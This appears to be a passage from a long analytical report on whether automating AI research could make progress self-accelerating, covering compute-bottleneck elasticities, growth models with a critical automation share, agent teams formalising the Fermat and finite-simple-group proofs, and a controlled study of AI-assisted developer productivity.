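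The conversion also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than usual. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers have become much more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. If the company ends up with twice as much as it would otherwise have had, doubling the overall pace requires a labour uplift of 3 instead of 5.3, using Redwood Research's weights. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for such extra compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half.

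### Whether experiment compute sets a ceiling

In a Cobb-Douglas model, enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. Sceptics of a fast speed-up doubt that this is true of AI research. They argue that machine learning is an experimental subject and that nobody can work out from first principles which ideas will succeed. Researchers can waste less compute by designing better experiments, but once the designs are as good as possible, additional researchers have no compute to test their ideas on.

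Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quantifies this objection before arguing against it. It applies the constant-elasticity formula to labour and experiment compute, with equal weights and compute held fixed. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 limits software progress to twice its present speed, even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers. Epoch AI had used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which gives a limit of roughly six times the present speed. At 0.83 the limit is 32 times, and at 1 there is no limit.

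These ceilings apply to software progress, and the ceilings on overall progress are lower. Because software supplies half to two thirds of overall progress, a limit of six on software means a limit of about 3.5 to 4.3 overall. The shortage also slows progress well before it reaches the ceiling. With the manufacturing figure, tripling software progress takes an uplift of more than 20, compared with 9 under Cotra's equal weighting. If the elasticity is 0.5, no amount of labour can triple software progress, and AI labour alone could never double the overall pace.

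Part of Forethought's reply is that economists estimated these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while a jump to millions of AI researchers would change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and the median guess was six times as fast. If that is even roughly right, the manufacturing ceiling is too low, because a company of today's best researchers would already reach it and AI could go beyond them. This is weak evidence, though, because it rests on eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

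Good researchers also get more out of the same compute. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers named computing power for large experiments as a possible bottleneck, but they also expected gains from better experimental design, fewer subtle bugs and quicker analysis of results. A laboratory can stop an experiment once it has clearly failed, or test an idea on a smaller model. The researchers also mentioned a separate problem, the time experiments take to run. If each experiment requires a week of training before anyone can plan the next, a sequence of ten takes at least ten weeks, however quickly AI does everything in between. More chips would let the laboratory run other sequences in parallel, but would not necessarily shorten this one.

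Small experiments help only if their results carry over to large models. A sceptic can argue that progress is limited by experiments near the size of the largest training runs, and a laboratory can run only a few of those. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run has fallen. If they were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and it did not. I find this the best argument in the exchange, although the evidence comes from a period when laboratories were also hiring quickly, and the extra staff may have hidden the effect of the shortage.

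In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity at AI companies from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. With total research compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute and there would be no ceiling. With near-frontier experiments as the input, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments would be perfect complements.

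The result depends almost entirely on which of these two models is used, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

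Anthropic's recent progress is some evidence against the lowest ceilings. METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That would mean AI had made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly more than an elasticity of 0.5 allows. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, however, the speedup is within that limit. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the effects of a ceiling of six or 32 might not be visible that soon.

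A company could measure the elasticity much more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost no progress, compute is already the bottleneck.

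## When partial automation makes progress accelerate itself

The speed-up calculations so far treat AI's ability as fixed. When faster research also improves the AI used in research, progress accelerates itself only if better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

### The critical share

A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 captures this race. Let *A* be the level of software, which doubles when a company needs only half as much computing power for the same result, and let *E* be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

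growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, doubling the effort makes software progress 68 per cent faster, and each doubling of software makes further progress 29 per cent slower. A research staff of fixed size would therefore advance more and more slowly.

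The ratio λ/β, called *r*, is 1.5 in this example. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains *r* as the number of times output doubles when the total research input so far doubles. Better software can make AI smarter as well as more efficient to run, and the paper counts a gain in quality as a doubling if it is as useful as doubling efficiency.

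Suppose AI does a share *f* of research tasks and people do the rest, while the number of people and the amount of computing power stay the same. Suppose also that AI labour grows in proportion to *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI workers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes this assumption for the case where AI does all the work. If the tasks combine as in a Cobb-Douglas model, research effort is proportional to *A*^*f*, and the growth rate of software is proportional to *A*^(λ*f* − β). Progress speeds up as software improves if λ*f* is greater than β, that is, if *f* exceeds the critical share, 1/*r*.

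The critical share is 67 per cent when *r* is 1.5 and 80 per cent when *r* is 1.25. If *r* is one, even full automation only keeps the pace steady. If *r* is below one, no share is enough, because ideas get harder to find faster than a fully automated laboratory can add effort.

The table shows the effect on software's doubling time, in months, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. AI's share stays constant within each row, and the first doubling takes 12 months in every row, so only the later doubling times differ between rows.

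| Share of tasks that AI does | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 13.1 | 17.0 | 26.2 |
| 60% | 12 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| 67% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 70% | 12 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| 80% | 12 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 12 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

A laboratory that goes from 60 to 70 per cent automation crosses the critical share, but this shortens its second doubling by less than three weeks. By the tenth doubling, roughly a decade later, the difference is six months. Neither the capability of its models nor the pace of research jumps at the crossing, but research that had been slowing down starts to speed up. On this model, Yudkowsky was right that the loop has a threshold, and Christiano was right that a smooth rise in automation can cross it without anything sudden happening.

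Progress can also speed up below the critical share. While AI's share climbs from 20 to 60 per cent, the pace can rise because AI is adding labour, just as it rises when a company hires people or buys chips. Once the share stops climbing, the pace falls again because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs.

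Taken literally, the bottom row of the table implies a singularity, where software becomes infinitely good in finite time. Each doubling takes 16 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a little over six years. No real system does this. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that frictions would normally slow such growth long before the singularity and bend it into an S-curve, though they don't know when this would happen in AI research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use human population as a historical example. It took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion. Growth has slowed since then because people chose to have smaller families, not because they ran out of ideas for growing food, so a feedback loop can also stop accelerating because of a factor that nobody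 was worried about.

### When people's tasks hold up the rest

This way of modelling automated research goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). It divides the work of producing ideas into tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. In one of its Cobb-Douglas examples, growth explodes even though machines do only half the tasks in research and half in ordinary production, as long as a 1 per cent increase in ideas raises output by more than 0.5 per cent. The machines are capital that the economy pays for out of its output. The software model replaces this capital with AI workers, whose number grows as software improves.

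But Aghion and colleagues thought it more natural to assume that tasks are harder to substitute than this, with an elasticity below one. Growth then explodes only if machines do every task. If machines take over some more tasks and automation then stops, research gets a boost, but its long-run growth rate stays the same (unless ideas never get harder to find). They trace this to the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

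The formula for the critical share depends on how much research effort rises when AI labour grows by 1 per cent. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the rise is always *f* per cent, however much AI labour there already is. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the rise shrinks as AI labour becomes plentiful, because the tasks people do increasingly limit research effort. Exceeding the critical share then no longer guarantees that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose *r* is 1.5 and the share of tasks AI does stays at 80 per cent, well above the critical 67 per cent. While AI and people put equal labour into each task, 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.8 per cent to research effort, and progress accelerates. After software has doubled once, the same percentage increase adds only 0.67 per cent, just enough for a steady pace. After another doubling it adds 0.5 per cent, and progress slows.

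Automating a higher share of tasks postpones the end of the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. If AI does 99 per cent of the tasks, acceleration lasts for between five and six doublings, which makes software about 50 times as efficient as at the start. People who say that the last human tasks will stop an intelligence explosion may therefore be right about the mathematics, but there could still be enormous progress first.

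Acceleration continues only if automation keeps advancing. Aghion and colleagues modeled a steady case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth continues at a constant rate but doesn't accelerate. With an *r* of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.5, halving the human share every year makes software eight times as efficient each year. Halving it every two years makes software about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

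Aghion and colleagues took the rate of automation as given. In AI research, better software presumably helps automate the next task, as Tadepalli assumes, which gives the loop another way to accelerate. In the same example, progress speeds up if each doubling of software removes more than about a fifth of the tasks still left to people. If research tasks are strong complements, then how quickly the human share is shrinking matters more than its current size.

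### How long a crossing could stay hidden

The simple model assumes that better software helps with research immediately. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay between one model and the next into the equations. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how strongly gains in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that productivity gain that remains after the whole development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. This σ is not the elasticity of substitution. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if *R* is above one, but its effect dies out if *R* is below one. In the simple Cobb-Douglas model, *R* equals *f* × *r*, so Burtsev's threshold and the critical share are the same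 condition.

By Burtsev's measure, χ, people can remain part of a self-amplifying loop. A company whose researchers quickly check and use what AI produces can have a high χ, while an AI that works entirely alone can have a low one if most of its results fail the company's tests. Human review could also become the bottleneck as the volume of AI work grows, and χ would then fall even though the models were improving.

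Because of the delay, the effect of an improvement in a self-amplifying loop can grow at most *R*-fold per development cycle, as with Yudkowsky's *k*, however much work a company does in that time. With an *R* of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least 3.6 years to double. Burtsev also shows that the growth rate of the effect passes smoothly through zero at the threshold, so a loop that has just crossed it looks like ordinary progress. In his basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing *R*. Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification, and a company would have to estimate *a*, χ and σ over several model generations to know which side of the threshold it is on.

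*R* can also fall back below one. In Burtsev's scenarios, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and σ is 2/(1 − capability), which rises without bound near the limit. If the realised gain, χ*a*, stays at 3, *R* starts at 1.5, falls to one a third of the way to the limit, and is 0.75 halfway, where Burtsev places artificial general intelligence. Self-amplification would then end before AI reached that level. These numbers are only illustrative, and a new kind of model architecture could move the limit further away or raise the gain.

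Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts" rather than a lasting acceleration. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses 50 per cent of their capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. And if training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, making one of them ten times as efficient saves only 45 per cent of the total, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other step too.

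Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough for the feedback loop. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check, because a program either reaches the same result with less compute or doesn't. AI could become very good at such work, and at mathematics and coding, while improving much more slowly at tasks whose results are hard to judge. Software efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on much of the economy. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, but they add that a narrow system might discover a way of learning that also helps with broad tasks.

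### Loops through other fields and other companies

An *r* below one rules out self-acceleration only if AI improves nothing but software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say that when AI has fully automated several loops, such as those through software and chip design, one can add up their values of *r*. Under partial automation, with the same Cobb-Douglas assumptions as before, one first multiplies each *r* by AI's share of the work in that field. Suppose *r* is 0.9 for software and 4 for chip technology. If AI did all software research and nothing else, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow down. If it also did 5 per cent of chip research, the total would rise by 0.2 to 1.1, and the two fields together would accelerate.

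*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory, modeling research as a network of sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in others more productive. As ideas get harder to find, automation can compensate through two channels that reinforce each other. In the technological channel, better software and hardware help research in many sectors. In the economic channel, higher output pays for more research and computing power.

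Whether growth becomes explosive depends on all of these links together. They can be set out in a table with a row and a column for every technology or stock of capital. Each entry gives the percentage increase in one's rate of improvement when another is 1 per cent more advanced. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, including those that pass through several sectors. With only one sector, the condition reduces to the critical share.

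In one of their simulations, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. This 5 per cent can have a large effect because full automation has already brought the software loop close to its threshold, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.2. The simulation is less informative about whether partial automation of software research would be enough, since it assumes that software research no longer needs people. Because the model also allows output to become infinite, it is safer to read the six years as a sign that growth would become very fast within years than as a date.

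The economic channel also works within a single company. A better model brings in revenue, which the company spends on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues say this is obviously happening already, but they leave it out of their main calculation, partly because the larger economic loops are slower than the software loop. Leaving it out makes their calculation conservative about whether progress will eventually accelerate, but probably makes little difference over a few months.

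Burtsev applies the same mathematics to competing companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, so neither would accelerate alone. If improvements at each company also add 0.4 to the other's number, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the pair has a combined number of 1.1. An outside assessment of one company could then correctly find that its internal loop is too weak to accelerate alone, even though the industry has crossed the threshold. Secrecy between companies, or delays in giving competitors access to the best models, would weaken the loop between them.

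### How close the loop is to the threshold

Burtsev doesn't estimate whether *R* is above one today, but Cunningham and colleagues give an estimate that they call very rough. In their version of the condition, the product of three numbers has to exceed one: the return to research (the same as *r*), the amount by which research effort rises with AI capability, and the amount by which capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. The last two together replace *f* in the simple model.

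They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging from how scores have risen with training compute, tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. With a return of one, tripling research effort triples efficiency, so the loop sustains itself if the resulting seven points triple research effort again. That requires each point to add about 15 per cent to effort. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differed by one point.

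To estimate the actual uplift per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over the 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, a little over half the rate needed for progress to accelerate itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not yet accelerating itself but that the feedback is getting stronger.

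The true average for that period was probably lower than 9 per cent. They think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures labour uplift rather than total research effort. Weighting labour and compute equally, as Cotra does, lowers the gain to about 4 per cent per point.

But whether the loop crosses the threshold depends on how much the next point adds, which can be far from the average over 16 points. If AI had contributed nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight, each of those would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The result also depends on *r*. In one estimate that they list but do not use, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold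 a year. With research effort still tripling, this would put *r* at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 per cent per point, so their estimate of 9 per cent would exceed it. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was below the threshold for most of the past two years, but weak evidence about late 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the loop's strength from company accounts, using the share of the research budget spent on running AI workers as the weight of AI labour. The calculation also requires an estimate of how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies, for which they give a range based on older studies. At the top of that range, the loop sustains itself once computing power for AI workers takes up about half of the research budget, while at the bottom even the entire budget would fall slightly short. They found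 no published data on this budget share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and only the second would put the company near the threshold.

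## From research tool to autonomous labour that can be copied

An assistant that completes a programmer's lines of code needs little computing power, because it is idle while the programmer thinks. An agent with a goal keeps working overnight, and a company can run a thousand copies of it at once. AI is then a kind of labour whose quantity depends on how much computing power the company has. A laboratory could hardly spend half of its research budget on AI workers if a person had to start and check every piece of their work.

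### From completing a line to running a programme

This change runs through roughly five stages, although a laboratory may use several of them on the same day. In the completion stage, the AI suggests the next few lines of code and a person accepts or rejects them. The work goes only as fast as the person can type and read. If typing code takes a fifth of a researcher's day and completion halves that time, the researcher gets about 11 per cent more done.

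In a supervised task, a researcher asks the AI for one function or one bug fix and then checks the result. Checking now limits the researcher's speed more than typing does. Suppose a task would take an hour by hand, but only ten minutes to instruct the AI and check its work. A researcher who did nothing else would finish six days' worth of such tasks in one day. Better models can raise this ratio by handling longer tasks, or by making so few mistakes that a quick check is enough.

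In a delegated project, the AI gets a goal that would keep a person busy for days, such as building an experiment, running it and reporting the outcome. If 40 hours of work requires two hours of a researcher's attention, the ratio of work to attention is 20. Human review is still the limit, but the researcher can't retrace every step and must decide whether to believe the report. A badly chosen goal also wastes more than it used to, since days may pass before anyone notices. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent, for work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, covers this stage and later ones.

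In a team of agents, a lead agent usually splits up the job, and the others do the parts and check each other's work. People don't need to look at each part, so the amount of human review stops growing with the number of agents. Output now depends on the computing power available to run the agents and on whether people can think of enough questions worth a whole team's time.

In a self-directed programme, AI also chooses the questions and decides what to try next. This is full automation, and the remaining limit is computing power for the agents and their experiments.

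Before that last stage, a laboratory can use only as much AI labour as its people can oversee or its chips can run, whichever is less. If 200 researchers can each oversee as much AI labour as 20 full-time workers would supply, together they can oversee 4,000 workers' worth. But if the chips can run only 1,000 workers' worth, making supervision easier won't give the laboratory more AI labour.

### Agent teams on two very long proofs

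Some of the best-documented agent teams have worked on formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalise Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the project involved 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, 29,500 theorems and about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes.

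People did little during the run. According to Anthropic's day-by-day record, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. Their main contribution was designing the platform the agents worked on. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, which the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), Peng's laboratory there, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. Any agent could see which unproved piece to take next.

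The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the argument of about 15,000 pages for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. People seem to have done more here than in the Fermat run. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, which started from a blueprint from Axiom, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

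The time people need to check delegated work usually limits how much they can delegate, but it did not limit either project. A person reading a thousand lines an hour would need more than six working years to read the Fermat proof, but Lean checks it automatically.

### Supply that follows computing power

A company that wants twice as many human researchers has to find, hire and train them, but it can double its AI agents by doubling its computing power or by running the same model on half as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The saving may be smaller in practice, because more advanced models may need much more computing power.

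The supply of hardware for agents is growing about as fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models, and finds that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI built the index because a new chip can be much better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Dividing the two figures shows that a unit of raw computing power could run nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

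In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of memory chips to estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of today's best agents. Since agents also work at night and on weekends, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If 1 per cent of those hours went to AI research, the field would gain the hours of 1.4 to 7 million people. But Li and Bye count only hours, and an hour of an agent's work can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

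Customers want the same chips. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, doubts that laboratories can afford to keep spending the same share of their growing compute on their own research, especially once they go public and investors look at their costs. So far, though, OpenAI's researchers have been rapidly increasing their use of coding agents. Valued at the prices outside customers pay, that use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, while the world's computing capacity would grow 4.6-fold, so the doubling can't go on for long.

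### Shared knowledge and shared errors

When a company trains a better model, every copy has the new skill as soon as the company installs it. An agent's discoveries during a project spread less easily. Other agents learn of them only if the agent writes them down where the others will look, which is why the early Fermat attempts failed and the shared tree helped. On the fifth day of the successful run, the platform marked a major theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur as proved. About three minutes later, three agents noticed this within 25 seconds of each other.

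Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. Three reviewers who make mistakes independently would all overlook it one time in a thousand. Three copies that always make the same mistakes would all overlook it one time in ten, so the two extra reviews would not help catch it.

Real copies are somewhere in between. Agents in the Fermat run usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a false claim. Both used the same model, but they were doing different work, which was apparently enough for one to notice what the other had missed. Lean also gave the team a check that didn't depend on the model's judgment.

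Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that harmless quirks in individual agents could compound into an unwanted overall result when many agents work together. It also describes agents as efficient when one calls on another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but much worse at dealing with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

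In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that worked for different simulated users but had to share something, such as a budget. In all four of their environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget. The tasks were everyday ones, but a laboratory where every researcher's agents compete for the same experiment compute resembles these tests in some ways more than it resembles the Fermat run, in which all the agents had one goal.

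### A hundred copies or one faster worker

Jones's growth model allows for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, 100 copies of a worker have ten times the effect of one, and if λ is 0.75, they have about 32 times the effect. This exponent doesn't apply to speed, so a single worker running ten times faster has the full tenfold effect.

The shortage of compute for experiments causes a separate loss, which Cotra's equal weighting also models as a square root. If both losses apply, taking the square root twice means that 100 copies make software progress only 3.2 times as fast, the same gain as from one worker at ten times the speed.

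Customers can already choose between running more copies of an agent and running one faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price per token, so an agent in this mode costs up to five times as much per hour. The same money could buy five ordinary agents, which have 2.2 times the effect of one if λ is one half and 3.3 times if it is 0.75. At 2.5 times the speed, one fast agent is therefore better than five ordinary ones only in the first case. Fast mode is also less attractive if the agent spends much of its time waiting for experiments, which don't run any faster.

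In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with a much larger team, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They needed 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). No researcher steered the agents, and instead of Prove2Me they had general-purpose tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. But the model was newer, and the agents started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding copies.

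The totals show that the gain came from more than adding agents. The second team wrote a third as many tokens as the first, and its proof was one-seventh as long. It finished in a ninth of the time, so it wrote tokens only about three times as fast. If the first team's "dozens" of agents meant about 50, the second had 20 times as many, so each agent wrote much less per hour. Some may have been waiting for tasks or for Lean. Ordinary computers were also a limit. When Anthropic tried 100 agents on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

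FormaTheoria, a system built by a team from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, provides a more direct measurement. It runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. The journalist 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. Under the square-root rule, that speedup would take about 18 workers.

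FormaTheoria's project, which formalised four theorems from the classification, also suggests a limit on how much adding agents can speed up work. One of its proofs formed a network of 30,298 mathematical statements, with the longest chain of dependence running through 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depended on, even unlimited agents could work at most 66 times as fast as one. In formalisation, agents can avoid this wait by using lemmas that other agents have stated but not yet proved. Researchers who need an experiment's result still have to wait for the experiment to run.

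### What the proofs leave open about research

The Fermat agents had a known goal and most of the steps to reach it, because they followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. A mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic likewise says that the verification is the new part, and contrasts it with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

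Axiom's project needed somewhat more invention. The published record contained many small errors, and the project had to depart from it at 34 noteworthy points. It also produced a new result in group theory. Agents can therefore help repair a faulty plan, at least when a proof checker shows them exactly where it fails.

AI research also has automatic checks, but they can be slow and expensive, since testing a new training method may require a large training run. No automatic check exists for whether a line of work deserves another six months. Lambert thinks current methods solve problems people know how to state but don't work nearly as well on harder problems whose answers can only partly be verified. He regards the progress in mathematics as an exception. He can believe that designing and testing experiments will soon go ten times faster, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming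 hypotheses and building intuition. The weak results in Owen and Bye's test are consistent with that view.

The Fermat record also contains a little evidence about judgment. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. The error did no harm, since they needed the theorem anyway. But someone who overestimates the time needed by a factor of ten when choosing between research projects will reject many that were worth doing.

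### Whether delegation brings a jump

The argument for a sudden speed-up is that the last human step can hold up all the others. Suppose agents need a human decision after every four hours of work, and each decision takes an hour to arrive. Without the person, the work would go 25 per cent faster. If the agents become ten times as fast, they need a decision every 24 minutes but still wait an hour for each one. Removing the person would then make the work 3.5 times as fast. The longer a laboratory keeps a slow human step while its agents improve, the more the work speeds up when it removes that step.

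Forethought gives another reason to expect a fairly sudden change in software. Software tasks are less varied than those in chip design or factory construction, and there is more data online from which AI can learn them, so AI may master many of them at about the same time.

But human attention per unit of work has been shrinking gradually. It can go from ten minutes for an hour's task to two hours for a week's project, and then to a few comments over an 11-day run. The second Fermat team had no researcher steering it and was faster, but its speed has several other explanations. People contributed earlier, by choosing the theorem and giving the agents 60 statements to prove. Lambert argues that AI will not become an "AI researcher" all at once, because its abilities are so uneven compared with a person's. He expects slow diffusion, with a long tail of tasks left over.

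The possible size of a jump depends on how much AI labour is unused for lack of supervisors when the last human step is automated. The 200 researchers in the earlier example could supervise AI labour equal to 4,000 workers. If the laboratory has only enough chips to run 1,000, full automation frees the researchers' time but adds no AI labour. If it has enough to run 100,000, the AI labour in use suddenly grows 25-fold, and its effect grows about fivefold under the square-root rule.

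Laboratories have little reason to leave that many chips idle while customers want more tokens than they can get. A gradual transition is therefore more likely as long as research keeps a steady share of the chips. But a company could move chips from customers to research within days if it decided that the research was worth more than the lost revenue. Full automation would make this much more attractive, since the extra agents would no longer need anyone to oversee them. Moving the chips could then make research speed up suddenly, even if the models had improved smoothly.

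## Controlled experiments on AI in research work

How fast a laboratory can hand work to agents depends on how much AI speeds up a person and on what agents achieve on their own. Researchers have tested both. The experiments are small compared with a laboratory's real work, but most include a comparison that company records lack, such as similar tasks done with and without AI.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

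*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments, which METR ran in early 2025 with AI tools that are now long out of date. The 16 participants were open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each and reported how long each one took. When they used AI, they mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

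Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, which suggests that they misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general.

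Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an agent working alone on a few of the same tasks wrote code that often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

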